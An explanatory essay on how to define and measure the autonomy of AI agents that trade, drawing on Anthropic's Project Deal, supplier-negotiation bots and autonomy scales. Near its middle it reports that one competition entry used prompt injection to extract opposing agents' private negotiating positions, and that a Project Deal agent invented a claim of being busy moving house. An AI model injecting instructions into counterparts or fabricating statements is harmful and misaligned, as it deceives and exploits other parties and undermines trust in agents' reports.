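# How to judge and measure the autonomy of AI agents in markets

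## Market agents and the human work behind them

A market agent is an AI system that can make offers, agree deals or place orders through software tools. The person or organisation it trades for is called its principal. In November 2026 OpenAI launched a payment service that lets its agents buy from web shops. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026), the service starts with Pro subscribers in the United States and requires a security check for every purchase. Eleven months earlier the AI company Anthropic had let agents running on its Claude models trade the belongings of 69 of its employees for a week. According to Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), the agents closed 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and no employee approved any of them.

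In the first system, a person approves every payment. In the second, people did a good deal of work before and after the trading but none during it. Some people would call either system an autonomous agent, so the term is definite only when it specifies what an agent does without people and for how long. Determining that requires first identifying where people are involved.

The word "agent" has no settled definition. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) compares two companies' definitions. OpenAI's focuses on handing over a task, describing agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", while Anthropic's focuses on who picks the steps, describing them as systems in which language models "dynamically direct their own processes and tool usage".

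### How a market agent works

Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, count a system as an agent only if it runs in a loop. A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, plans a step. The system acts on the plan, observes the outcome, and the model plans again. ("Plans" is shorthand: the model produces output that people would associate with planning if a person had produced it.)

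The model only produces output, mostly text. The harness, the software around it, calls the model repeatedly, runs its tools and feeds back the results. Suppose a principal asks for a desk lamp under $30. The model writes a search request, the harness sends it to a shop and returns the listings, and the model picks a lamp and writes an order. The agent also needs a means of payment that the shop will accept, which the model can't produce by reasoning. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be ‘safe and easy to use’* that the user of ChatGPT Wallet reviews the items, the total and the card, then approves the purchase with a check such as a fingerprint or face scan. The payment network issues a token, a stand-in card with its own number, security code and expiry date, so that neither the shop nor the agent sees the real one. To finish the task, the harness passes the shop's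 confirmation back to the model.

The software around the model causes the pause for the fingerprint. Reid and colleagues note that a harness can contain approval checkpoints of this kind. Without the checkpoint, the same model could buy the lamp and ask nobody, so a reader can learn very little from the model's name about how much people are involved.

### What autonomy is, and what it is easy to confuse with

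Autonomy is the extent to which an agent operates without human involvement. Automation, agency, capability and authority all get mixed up with it.

Automation is the execution of steps without a person, whether or not the system chose the steps. *Autonomy Reconsidered*, by Goodrich, Adams and Scheutz, gives the example of a toaster that applies the same heating time to every bread, including the kinds that burn. A market equivalent would be a script that cuts the price of every unsold item by 5% each Monday. It runs without a person but makes no decisions. The paper also proposes a ratio called "fulfilment", |SP| / |BP|, where BP is the set of all courses of events that a system can produce within a time limit and SP is the subset that reaches its goal. A thermostat with a strong enough air conditioner scores a perfect 1 at keeping a room cool, because it succeeds from every starting temperature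 without help. A system can therefore be independent while doing almost nothing. *Foundation-Model-Based Agents in Industrial Automation* (2026) takes up the account of the researcher Kaber, who bases autonomy on viability, independence and self-governance and likewise does not treat it as a higher level of automation.

Agency is the capacity to form an intention and act on it, with "intention" used loosely enough to apply to software. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) links agency to the tools an agent has. An agent with only a calculator has little agency, even if it runs all day unsupervised. An agent that shops through ChatGPT Wallet has a lot of agency because it can browse, choose and pay, but it cannot complete any purchase without its user.

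Capability is what an agent can do when tested, whatever its principal permits in use. In its experiment, Anthropic ran four copies of the market in parallel, and in two of them it randomly assigned each participant either Claude Opus 4.5, its strongest model at the time, or Claude Haiku 4.5, a small one. An Opus agent sold a broken folding bicycle for $65, while a Haiku agent sold the same bicycle, for the same seller and to the same buyer, for $38. Both agents had the same freedom to close the deal. Across the items that each model sold once in those two runs, Opus got $3.64 more on average, in a market where the median price was $12. Capability can also exceed the freedom an agent uses. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study of how customers use its agents, found signs that models could handle more independence than they exercised.

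Authority is the set of decisions an agent may make. *Separating Capability from Permission*, by Zheng, Dong and colleagues at ExxonMobil (2026), compares it with the position of an employee who could do a task alone but must still ask first. In their scheme, capability sets only the upper limit, and the organisation chooses how much to permit within it. *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (2026) describes authority as the institutional side of agency, like a police officer's power of arrest, which a bystander cannot gain through skill. In a Mastercard example reported by Fortune (2026), a coffee shop authorises an agent to buy advertising for a launch. The limits can be built into the payment credential. Under OpenAI's *Delegated Payment Spec*, a token works only up to a maximum amount and until an expiry date, so an agent cannot use it to buy a better offer that costs more than the maximum.

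Feng and colleagues measure an agent's autonomy by how far its designers let it operate without its user, meaning whoever made the request. They sort agents by five roles the user can take, from operator to observer. This works well for a research assistant, but a market agent also depends on people who didn't ask it for anything, such as a payment company's fraud team, whoever keeps the server running and perhaps a courier. A measure of its autonomy has to account for their involvement too.

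### A definition for agents that handle money

Mao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a survey of security in agentic commerce (buying and selling by AI agents), offer a definition made for finance. An autonomous financial agent is software that runs on one or more large language models and meets four conditions:

1. It keeps a lasting state that includes assets and means of payment, such as a digital wallet, an account or a delegated payment credential.
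2. It plans and carries out financial transactions independently.
3. It does not need a person's approval for each transaction.
4. It deals with outside systems, such as payment networks, exchanges, blockchains and other agents.

This excludes trading tools that wait for a person to confirm, which Mao and colleagues call co-pilot systems. It also excludes programmatic traders, older bots that follow fixed rules and whose autonomy is debatable, and advisory agents, which can discuss money but cannot move it. One system that fits is OpenClaw, free software that lets anyone run an agent that controls the keys to its own cryptocurrency wallet. Businesses are more careful. Reid and colleagues consulted industry in mid-2026 and found that firms mostly gave their customer-facing agents narrow jobs with strict limits.

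The third condition is the one that mentions people, and it settles very little about them. An agent that pays through ChatGPT Wallet fails it today. OpenAI expects users to hand purchases over entirely in time, Constantin reports, within limits on spending, category or period. On the day a user made that switch the agent would satisfy the condition, with the same model, the same tools and the same company able to turn it off. (That day may be some way off for most shoppers. Visa expects the majority of agent purchases to keep a human approval at first, according to Fortune.)

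The agents in Anthropic's market traded without human approval, but people still did much of the work before and after the trading. Claude interviewed each participant for less than ten minutes about what to sell, what to buy and how to bargain, and the staff used the answers to write a custom prompt for each agent. The staff also gave each agent a budget of $100 and built the market in Slack, where agents took turns at random. Afterwards the participants brought in the goods, including a snowboard and a bag of ping-pong balls, and exchanged them in person. Nobody could correct an agent during the trading, and one man's agent bought him a snowboard identical to the one he already owned. The Anthropic team said they did not think anyone should deploy agents this way in the real world.

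The scale that Mao and colleagues give with their definition has the same gap. At Level 2, an agent makes a broad range of transactions within a policy, and people review it periodically. At Level 3, people set only high-level goals and constraints. People do not approve each transaction at either level, so the third condition cannot distinguish an agent whose principal reads the accounts every evening from one whose principal never reads them.

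An outsider may not be able to tell whether a person approves an agent's actions. Anthropic examined nearly a million tool calls (single uses of a tool) by customers' agents and warned that a person may later review the work of an agent that appears to run alone. Some of these agents ordered financial trades, but the company could not determine whether anyone had executed them.

### Four things people contribute

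Setup is everything people decide or build before the agent starts: its goals, limits and tools, and the rules of the market. It was most of the human work in Anthropic's experiment, and it tends to grow as supervision shrinks. Zheng and colleagues describe levels of autonomy. At A3, people watch the agent work and either approve its actions or keep a way to undo or soften them. At A4, they set the goals, success criteria and guardrails beforehand and approve no individual step. At A5, they write policies and delegate the decisions. Mistakes then tend to come from the design. An unsupervised agent may therefore depend on more human thought than one that asks for approval at each step.

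While an agent runs, people can approve its actions or intervene. Approval is a person's consent to a particular action before it takes effect, and intervention is a human act that corrects, redirects or stops an agent already at work. The two should be considered together because people substitute one for the other. Experienced users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, let more actions through without approval than new users do, but they also interrupt more often.

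Monitoring, by people or by software, makes intervention possible, but it matters little without the power to stop the agent. Anthropic's employees could follow two of the four markets on Slack while the agents bargained, but they could not change anything.

The last contribution is infrastructure control, the power to grant or withdraw the computers, models, accounts and money an agent needs. Outside companies hold much of this power. Constantin reports that United Airlines has announced it will block agents from booking tickets, that Amazon stops them from buying on its platform, and that fraud systems can decline a legitimate purchase because an agent made it. Even an agent that acts without human approval or supervision cannot buy a ticket from an airline that blocks it.

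There is a theoretical reason for keeping these apart. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) treats autonomy as a continuous property with several dimensions, which depends on self-directedness, self-sufficiency and the setting. The idea comes from the researcher Bradshaw, who defines self-directedness as freedom from outside control and self-sufficiency as the ability to take care of oneself. Setup, approval and monitoring mostly limit an agent's self-directedness, while dependence on other people's money and computers limits its self-sufficiency. An agent can have a lot of one and none of the other, and a single score would hide that difference.

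### An invented example: the bicycle agent

In an invented example, an agent buys used bicycles from private sellers online and resells them. It sells 100 a week at a margin of $12 each, or $1,200 a week. The margin is the resale price minus the purchase price, the marketplace's fees and the pay of the human couriers who collect and deliver the bicycles. It still has to cover computing costs and the time of anyone who looks after the agent. The owner of the business is the principal and does not approve individual deals.

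| Step | What the agent does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| Before the first trade | Nothing | The owner writes the goal and price limits, chooses the tools, opens the accounts, puts in the starting money and finds couriers |
| Finding a bicycle | Searches listings and estimates resale prices | Sellers post the listings |
| Buying | Makes offers and agrees a price within its limit | The seller accepts or refuses |
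| Paying | Orders the payment | Bank and marketplace staff run the checks that can block it |
| Collecting | Books a courier | The courier inspects, photographs and picks up the bicycle |
| Reselling | Writes the advertisement, answers questions, agrees a price | The buyer accepts or refuses |
| Delivering | Books a courier | The courier hands the bicycle over |
| Complaints | Gives refunds up to a set amount | The owner decides on larger ones |
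| Throughout | Records its actions in a log | The owner reads the log, can suspend the agent, and pays for the model and the server |

This agent meets all four conditions in the definition by Mao and colleagues. It would meet them whether the owner read the log daily or monthly, although about 14 sales would take place between daily readings and more than 400 between monthly ones.

The couriers are hard to classify. Riding a bicycle across town is labour that the agent arranges and the business pays for, and it gives the rider no say in the trade. But a courier who refuses to take a bicycle because its frame is cracked has stopped a purchase, which is an intervention whatever the courier's job title. The count of approvals, which is zero, would not show how much the agent relies on this kind of judgement.

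Human attention also costs money. If the owner's time is worth $30 an hour, the weekly $1,200 pays for 40 hours of it, or 24 minutes per bicycle sold, and leaves nothing for the model or the server.

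## What people decide before an agent starts trading

Before the bicycle agent can make an offer, its owner has to decide what it should look for, how much it may pay and who will collect the bicycle. The marketplace's rules already set who may trade there and when a sale becomes final. Setup includes both the owner's choices and these rules. For most market agents, it fixes the goal, the reservation prices, the negotiating instructions, the tools, the eligible counterparties, the market rules and the method of settlement (how goods and money change hands).

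A reservation price is the lowest price a seller will accept or the highest price a buyer will pay. If the seller's is S and the buyer's is B, they can agree only when B is at least S. At a price p between the two, the seller gains p − S and the buyer gains B − p, which add up to B − S whatever p is. A skilled agent can win its principal a larger share of that total, but it can't increase the total by haggling over the price.

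Market rules usually come from someone other than the principal. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (Aldridge, 2026) surveys how these rules turn orders into prices and allocations. An exchange that fills orders as they arrive favours the fastest trader. Collecting orders briefly and filling them together at a single price removes much of that advantage. Before any agent places an order, whoever picks the rule has influenced who wins, and perhaps how easily pricing agents can collude.

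### How Anthropic's staff set up Project Deal

People's choices before trading mattered a lot in Project Deal, the office market that Anthropic ran in December 2025, because the agents had no contact with their principals once trading began. Claude interviewed participants beforehand about items and prices, and they could add any instructions they liked. One employee, Rowan, wanted an agent that talked like a cowboy who had fallen on hard times. Another, Mikaela, let her agent buy one thing for under $5 as a gift to itself. It offered $3 for 19 ping-pong balls, a purchase that began with her instruction and stayed within her price limit.

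Anthropic paid out each $100 budget afterwards as a gift card, adding what the agent had earned and subtracting what it had spent. The agents wrote to one another in ordinary English, with no fixed bargaining protocol. People and agents divided the choices as follows:

| Choice | What people fixed | What they left to the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | The belongings for sale and the kinds of things to buy | Which items to pursue |
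| Reservation prices | Asking prices, minimum prices and the $100 budget | Offers and concessions within those limits |
| Negotiating instructions | Any tone or tactics the participant wanted | The wording, and tactics where the participant gave none |
| Tools | Posting an item, making an offer or closing a deal, all in Slack | Which of these to use on its turn |
| Counterparties | The agents of the other 68 participants | Whom to approach |
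| Market rules | Random turns and no consulting the principal | Nothing |
| Settlement | An exchange of goods in person and a gift card | Drawing up the agreed terms |

The four parallel markets, Runs A to D, all used the same interviews. Every agent in Runs A and D used Opus, the stronger model, while Runs B and C mixed Opus and Haiku. Only Run A led to real exchanges, and the staff didn't tell participants this until they had filled in a survey about the results of all four runs. Run A produced 186 deals from more than 500 listed items. The four runs produced 782 deals in total, at an average price of $20.05.

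One of those deals shows how agents bargain within the limits people set. Rowan's agent advertised for a bike of any kind and disclosed that it had up to $100 to spend, which a careful buyer would have kept private. The agent of a colleague named Celine asked $75 for the broken folding bicycle. Rowan's agent offered $55, and they settled on $65.

Suppose Celine would really have taken as little as $30 for the bicycle (an invented figure) and Rowan would really have paid up to $100. The trade was worth $70 to the two of them together, and at $65 each gained $35. At the $38 that a Haiku agent got, Celine would have gained $8 and Rowan $62. The total would still be $70, but the weaker model would have cost Celine $27 and saved Rowan the same amount.

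### What the stronger model changed

In Runs B and C, staff assigned the models at random, so differences between Opus and Haiku users are unlikely to come from the participants themselves. Participants completed about two more deals on average with Opus than with Haiku (p = 0.001, meaning a gap at least this large would occur about once in a thousand trials if the model made no difference). Items were also about seven percentage points more likely to sell with Opus, though the p-value of 0.057 just misses the usual cut-off of 0.05.

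Anthropic estimated that, across all 782 deals, an Opus seller got $2.68 more for the same item than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. In one case, an Opus agent asked $60 for a lab-grown ruby, attracted several bidders and sold it for $65. A Haiku agent asked $40 for the same ruby and came down to $35. The estimated differences may be somewhat too large, since they cover only completed deals and Opus agents may have been better at finding good opportunities.

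Buyers paid the most when they used Haiku and the seller used Opus. Those deals averaged $24.18, compared with $18.63 when both sides used Opus. In a blog analysis that draws on the experiment's technical appendix, dgallitelli reports averages of $18.84 for Haiku sellers with Opus buyers and $19.69 when both sides used Haiku. These four averages cover different mixtures of goods, so they are less reliable than the estimates for the same item.

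Participants hardly noticed the difference between models. On a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, they rated deals by Opus agents 4.05 and deals by Haiku agents 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred what their Opus agent had bought and sold and 11 preferred the Haiku result, a split that chance could easily produce. The choice of model was part of setup, and it affected results more clearly than anything else in the experiment. Participants neither chose the model nor detected which one they had been given, so a principal's satisfaction is weak evidence of how good the setup was.

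### What tough instructions changed

About 41% of participants asked for aggressive bargaining, according to dgallitelli. One told his agent to open with very low offers. Anthropic had Claude read the interviews to identify these people, then compared their results with everyone else's.

Aggressive sellers were not significantly more likely to sell an item. They got roughly $6 more for the items they sold, but they had also named asking prices about $26 higher in their interviews. After adjusting for this, the staff estimated the advantage at around $1, which chance could explain. Aggressive buyers paid $0.56 more on average, which chance could also explain (p = 0.778).

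This is weaker evidence against instructions having an effect than it may seem. The p-value for buyers implies a rough 95% range for the effect of tough instructions, from paying $3.30 less to paying $4.50 more. Opus saved its buyers $2.45, which is within that range, so tough instructions could have saved them as much without the experiment detecting it. The comparison of tones was also less controlled than the comparison of models. The same person often had both models, but each person chose a single tone, and people who chose different tones may also have differed in what they owned and how much they wanted to sell it.

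Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), a sequel, addressed this problem by varying the instructions. Employees in six offices each brought a book to give away and sent an agent to trade it. The staff then re-ran every trading floor dozens of times with different models and instructions, and again found that the model made more difference. Agents told to be tough and unsparing still had a slight advantage, according to 凤凰网's *AI帮你讨价还价？* (2026), a Chinese news site's summary of a Financial Times report. Some of the more cooperative agents accepted books lower on their lists so that everyone would get one.

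Instructions seem to have mattered more in a much larger competition. PYMNTS's *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can’t* (2026) describes a study led by MIT researchers, in which AI agents held more than 180,000 negotiations. Warm agents consistently beat cold ones, and opponents routinely walked away from an agent built to win no matter what. The overall winner prepared before each of its nearly 400 negotiations. The two findings may be compatible, because a line in a prompt about haggling hard changes the agent's tone, while instructions to prepare or build rapport change what it does.

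### The second snowboard

One man's agent bought him a snowboard he already owned, after an interview that lasted less than ten minutes. Anthropic found the purchase a little uncanny because the agent had guessed his taste exactly. But the agent didn't know that he already had the snowboard, which he could have told it in one sentence. Because the agent couldn't check with him before buying and he couldn't object, the deal went through.

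Anthropic measured this kind of gap in the book market. Participants ranked ten books, and the staff compared each ranking with the one that the person's agent had produced after a five-minute chat. The agents put 61% of the pairs of books in the right order, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. The agents traded well, and most of the market's shortfall came from what they didn't know about their principals.

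So the agents in both markets needed better information from people more than they needed better bargaining. The principal can spend longer on setup to provide it, or the agent can stop and ask, which reduces its autonomy while it runs. 凤凰网 reports that one question Anthropic is now weighing is how often an agent should consult its user during a negotiation.

### Unsupervised agents in a market that people built

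The unsupervised agents in Project Deal could not have traded without the channel, turn-taking program and prompts that the staff had prepared. The agents could agree to sell a snowboard but could not deliver it. If the participants had refused to bring in their belongings, no goods would have changed hands in any of the 186 deals.

The choice of counterparties also made it much safer to leave the agents unsupervised. Every agent belonged to a colleague, the staff had supplied the money, and Anthropic did not make the market especially competitive. Open markets are more adversarial. One successful entry in the competition that PYMNTS describes used prompt injection to get opposing agents to reveal their private negotiating positions. Prompt injection means putting text in a message so that the other side's model treats it as an instruction. An agent whose prompt contains its reservation price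 could lose most of its bargaining power this way.

Project Deal's agents also made things up. While arranging a day out with a colleague's dog, one claimed it had been busy moving into a new place. Anthropic saw this as an example of the risks of running such a system outside an experiment without more safeguards. The result shows that agents can close deals on their own for a week among friendly counterparties, but not how long they could keep doing so among strangers.

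### How companies set up supplier negotiations

Large companies have been automating negotiations with suppliers for several years, and they put much more work into setup. Fortune (2021) describes Pactum, a company whose software negotiates contracts too small to justify a human negotiator's time. Walmart was an early customer. According to Chain Store Age, Pactum's analysts begin each project by mapping the customer's "value function", meaning how much each possible term is worth to the customer.

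On a hypothetical $50,000 order, a 2% discount saves the buyer $1,000. If the buyer's cost of capital is 6% a year, paying 30 days earlier costs about $250. A negotiating agent given both figures can offer early payment in return for the discount and leave the buyer about $750 better off. It needs no other information about the buyer's finances, because a person has already used them to set a price on paying early.

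MIT Sloan Management Review's *Procurement in the Age of Automation* describes how Walmart and the shipping company Maersk divide supplier negotiations between people and a chatbot. Managers and buyers choose which suppliers to approach and define the acceptable trade-offs, such as a discount for earlier payment or a 60-day notice period in place of a right to cancel at will. Once these are in the program, the chatbot negotiates with a person on the supplier's side without the buyer, and it can conduct 2,000 negotiations at once.

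The article describes the results as deterministic, so the same inputs lead to the same outcome. That puts these chatbots close to automation, because much of what looks like bargaining by the software was decided earlier by a buyer. Walmart's electronic auctions are even closer to automation. Before the bidding, managers give weights to price, quality, service and other criteria, and the software ranks up to 150 suppliers by their weighted scores. If price carries little weight, a supplier that cuts its price barely moves up the ranking. The auction can finish in about two hours, even though the software exercises no judgement.

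MIT Sloan Management Review reports that Walmart's chatbot saved 7% to 10% on average, and that suppliers got earlier payment, better termination terms or a chance to sell more. Other figures are lower: one of Pactum's founders told Fortune in 2021 that Walmart gained 2.8% to 6.8% in profitability on each deal, and Fox Business' *Walmart using AI to negotiate cost, purchase terms with vendors* cites a company figure of 3% average savings across 2,000 suppliers.

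These percentages measure somewhat different things, and none comes from a randomised comparison. Companies generally offer their smallest suppliers standard terms that nobody negotiates, so much of the saving may come from negotiating at all. The percentages therefore don't show that the software bargains better than a person.

Walmart and Maersk both set limits before their software negotiates, but they differ in whether a person must approve the result. *How AI Is Reshaping Supplier Negotiations* (Revilla and Saenz, 2025) reports that Walmart lets software settle restocking terms for cheap, frequently bought goods without human approval, whereas at Maersk an expert approves the final agreement. Autonomous negotiation has grown considerably since Walmart's first trial. Pactum, which provides the service, now has more than 50 large companies as customers and counts more than 2,500 autonomous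 negotiations at Honeywell alone.

### How to measure setup

There is no agreed measure of setup. Three proposed measures are the human hours per deployment, the number of choices people fix in advance, and the change in results when someone removes an instruction. The second and third adapt methods that researchers already use for other purposes.

The 69 interviews in Project Deal lasted up to 10 minutes each, so they took at most 11.5 hours of participants' time, or 3.7 minutes for each of the 186 real deals. Staff probably spent far longer on the market and the prompts, but Anthropic doesn't report those hours. A useful measure would give separate hours for principals, the people who run the market and whoever supplies the agent, because any one of these figures alone can make setup look trivial.

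Dividing hours by deals also makes agents look more independent than they are. The same interviews fed all four markets, so the participants' time falls to 53 seconds per deal across the 782 deals. Yet the agents in the fourth market were no more autonomous than those in the first. Similarly, if a hypothetical company spent 200 hours preparing to negotiate with 2,000 suppliers, the average would be six minutes per supplier, and less if it reused the preparation the next year. It is better to report total hours alongside the number of deals and how long the setup lasted before someone had to revise it.

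Anthropic's study of Claude Code used an automated classifier to sort the decisions in each programming session into planning (what to do) and execution (how to do it), and to attribute each one to the user or to Claude. Users made about 70% of the planning decisions and 20% of the execution decisions. A similar count for trading agents could record who set each limit. This differs slightly from scoring who came up with the task, since an agent may think of a purchase itself and still be bound by someone else's budget.

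How autonomous the agents in Project Deal appear depends heavily on what the evaluator counts. People influenced all seven rows of the table above, so counting rows makes the agents look tightly controlled. But the agents made 186 deals in which they chose the trading partner, the price and when to agree without help, so they look almost free if the evaluator counts deals. An evaluator can reduce this problem by listing the choices before looking at the agent and recording whether people gave an exact value, a range or nothing for each.

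Under that scheme, a Project Deal seller specified exactly which items to sell, gave a range for the price, and left the choice of buyer open among colleagues' agents. A Walmart buyer gives an exact list of suppliers and ranges for the terms. Written mandates would make these decisions easier to classify. 凤凰网 reports that Anthropic has explored having users provide a signed document that confirms the agent's task and the rules it must follow.

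**Removing an instruction.** The third measure tests how much a particular choice matters. An evaluator runs a market many times with an instruction and many times without it, keeping everything else the same, then subtracts one average result from the other. The evaluator must compare this difference with the variation between runs with the same setup, since agents rarely behave the same way twice.

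In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues (2026) gave each simulated user an agent and made the agents share something, such as the money for a group food order. A rule that blocked agents from ordering until they had read their messages rescued more failed orders than running them again without the rule. The reruns were a useful control because some of the rule's apparent benefit could have been luck. Where the agents shared a budget, a designated leader and clearly stated priorities helped instead, so an instruction that helps in one market may not help in another.

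Project Deal was a proper test of this kind for the model, which the staff assigned at random, but not for tone, because nobody removed the aggressive instructions and ran the market again. Project Swap comes closest to the full method. None of the three measures the importance of a spending limit very well, since an agent that never comes near its limit will behave the same way without it. The limit matters in the rare cases when something goes wrong, and an evaluator would have to create such a case deliberately, for instance by offering the agent an attractive item priced above its limit.

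Reversing the third measure, by adding a sentence about what the man already owned and running the market again, would have shown how much that sentence affected the snowboard purchase. Removing instructions one by one would never have found the cause, because no instruction caused the purchase.

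## Human approval and intervention while an agent runs

The man who ended up with two snowboards in Project Deal would probably have turned down the second one if his agent had asked him, but the rules prevented it from asking. Most deployed agents can stop to ask, and their principals can usually step in without being asked. How much people approve or redirect varies greatly, even between two copies of the same software.

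### The bicycle agent at five levels

Feng and colleagues illustrate their five user roles with a research assistant that has the same model, tools and request at every level. The bicycle agent can also illustrate these roles, with the business owner as its user.

At Level 1, the owner is an operator, who looks through the listings, picks the bicycles and agrees on the prices. The agent helps on request, for instance by estimating what a used touring bike will sell for. It may suggest an offer, but it sends nothing until the owner accepts.

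At Level 2, the owner is a collaborator. The owner and agent draft a plan together and divide the work. For example, the owner might judge the frames from photographs while the agent writes to sellers and books couriers. The owner can rewrite any message or take over a negotiation partway through.

At Level 3 the owner becomes a consultant and may no longer be able to take over. The agent makes its own plan, carries it out over a long period and asks the owner for knowledge it lacks, such as whether electric bicycles sell in winter. The owner can pause it and ask for changes, but only by sending it messages.

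At Level 4, the owner is an approver. The agent contacts them only when it can't continue alone, such as when a payment fails, a marketplace requires a password, or the owner chose in advance to approve that kind of purchase. A Level 3 agent might ask what kind of bicycle to buy, whereas a Level 4 agent would pick one and ask the owner to approve it.

At Level 5 the owner is an observer, and the agent handles every obstacle by itself. The owner can read its logs but can't cancel a purchase or change its plans. The owner's only control is an emergency switch that shuts everything down.

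The table below uses invented figures to show the cost of the owner's time. It assumes 100 bicycles and a margin of $1,200 a week, with the owner's work valued at $30 an hour.

| Owner's role | What the owner does | Time per week | Cost of that time | Margin left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | Finds and buys each bicycle with the agent's help, 20 minutes each | 33 h 20 min | $1,000 | $200 |
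| Collaborator | Checks photographs and handles some negotiations, 10 minutes each | 16 h 40 min | $500 | $700 |
| Consultant | Answers questions and comments on plans | 4 h | $120 | $1,080 |
| Approver | Says yes or no to each purchase, 30 seconds each | 50 min | $25 | $1,175 |
| Observer | Nothing that the agent requires | 0 | $0 | $1,200 |

Going from operator to approver saves the owner $975 a week. Dropping the approvals as well saves only another $25, though the agent may also win a few bicycles that would have gone to other buyers while the owner slept. The $25 assumes thirty seconds per approval, which is very little time to judge a bicycle. At five minutes each, approval would cost $250 a week, so the owner has a good financial reason to approve quickly. Feng and colleagues list this kind of rubber-stamping as an open problem at Level 4.

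The bicycle agent as first described doesn't fit any single level. Its owner resembles an observer in approving no purchases, but also decides on large refunds, which is an approver's job. An evaluator giving one number must ignore one of these facts. Grading each type of decision separately avoids this, perhaps with Level 5 for purchases and Level 4 for refunds.

In the scheme of Feng and colleagues, the user can be another AI system, so a user's approval is not always a person's approval. If a purchasing program hired the bicycle agent and approved every payment, the agent would be at Level 4 with no person involved.

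### Autonomy as a design decision

Feng and colleagues argue that autonomy is a design decision, separate from capability. The five versions of the bicycle agent, for example, could all run on the same model with the same tools. A developer can require a very capable agent to consult its user before every action, and can let a mediocre one run alone on a simple, well-defined task. A high score on a capability test therefore doesn't show an agent's level of autonomy, so they propose evaluations in which a user stands by to help.

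Feng and colleagues apply the argument to companies' safety rules, some of which treat an agent's ability to earn money by itself as a warning sign. Suppose a Level 5 agent can do this and a Level 4 agent fails only because it needs someone to click "approve". They point out that the two agents pose similar risks in practice. The owner of the bicycle business could turn one into the other by changing a setting, so an agent's current level is a poor guide to what it could do later. For a similar reason, the autonomy certificates they propose would lapse when an agent's tools or surroundings change.

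Capability still limits which levels of autonomy are worth choosing. A designer could run an agent at Level 5 even if it regularly mistook rusty bicycles for good ones, but the losses would eventually use up the money. The separation between autonomy and capability therefore holds less well for what a business can sustain over a year than for what a designer can choose on a given day.

Users as well as designers choose how much autonomy an agent has. Anthropic describes autonomy in a deployment as emerging from the model's behaviour, the way the user supervises it and the product's design. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) surveyed software developers, who rated the autonomy they gave their agents in 11 activities from 1 (close supervision) to 5 (independent work). The ratings varied much more between developers than between activities. Even for testing code, 12% kept the agent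 under close supervision, and even for planning, 13% let it work independently.

These are developers' descriptions of their own habits, and shop owners may differ. But if shop owners' habits are at all similar, a score from one owner's deployment will partly measure the owner. An evaluator would need several owners running the same agent to separate the owner's effect on the score from the agent's.

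### How other scales grade the same agent

Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank published a ten-level scale in 1978, in a report on remotely operated undersea vehicles. The levels differ in who chooses an action and what the computer tells the person about it. At Level 5, the computer picks an action and carries it out if a person approves. At Level 6, it informs the person in time to stop the action. At Level 7, it reports afterwards, and at Level 8, it reports only if asked. At Level 10, the computer decides whether to do the job and whether to tell anyone.

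In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) profile an agent by four properties instead of placing it on one scale: its autonomy, its efficacy, the complexity of its goals and the generality of what it can do. They grade autonomy from A.0 to A.5, in steps adapted from the levels for self-driving cars. Efficacy is how much an agent can change its surroundings and how much those surroundings matter. In their example, a financial adviser that can only recommend trades has much less efficacy than one that can execute trades worth millions of dollars.

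A bicycle agent might announce each purchase and pay ten minutes later unless the owner objects. This matches Level 6 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale exactly. It doesn't exactly fit any of the five user roles, because an approver has to consent before the purchase and an observer can't stop an individual purchase. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel would probably grade it A.4, the level for an agent that does everything itself under normal conditions while its principal handles exceptions.

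If the owner tests the same agent in a simulated market with play money, its place on Sheridan and Verplank's scale stays the same because the ten-minute rule hasn't changed, but its efficacy falls. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel give E.2 to an agent with limited impact that affects the world through human intermediaries, such as couriers, and E.1 to one that has the same impact inside a simulation. Replacing the couriers with robots would raise the first agent to E.3. A supervisor worried about losses would care more about these differences than about the ten-minute rule.

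All three schemes grade what the design allows or requires people to do. An agent is Level 6 whether its owner checks each announcement or sleeps through every ten-minute window. Finding out which kind of owner is typical requires records of use.

### How people supervise a deployed agent

The most detailed public records come from a study Anthropic published in February 2026, which used two sources. In Claude Code, researchers could follow whole sessions and see when people approved actions or interrupted the agent. The other source, nearly a million tool calls by customers' agents, covers many more kinds of work, but the researchers couldn't link the calls into sessions.

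A turn in Claude Code runs from the moment the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. Most turns were short, with a median of about 45 seconds, and the growth was in the rare long ones. The 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, nearly doubled from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026, then fell back somewhat.

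Anthropic acknowledges that turn length is a rough proxy for autonomy. A faster model finishes the same work sooner and so appears less autonomous. Turn length can also overstate autonomy, since a user may watch the whole of a 45-minute turn.

Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share was over 40%. Interruptions also rose with experience, from 5% of turns among people with around 10 sessions to about 9% among more experienced users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching for trouble.

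That is plausible, but there are other explanations. The product required approval by default, so some new users may not have changed the setting yet. Experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which need more correction. People who distrust the agent may stop using it before their 750th session, which would raise the average even if no one changed their habits.

In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, users most often stepped in to supply missing technical context or correct the agent (32%). They also interrupted because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%), or because they had already got enough help (7%). An evaluator who treated every interruption as a sign that the agent needed help would overstate how much it depended on people.

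The agent also stopped on its own initiative, and it asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. It stopped over a choice between approaches in 35% of cases and over a vague request in 13%, and in both situations the user acts as a consultant (Level 3). It stopped for missing passwords or access in 12% of cases and to request approval in 11%, and there the user acts as an approver (Level 4). One session can therefore move between the two levels several times.

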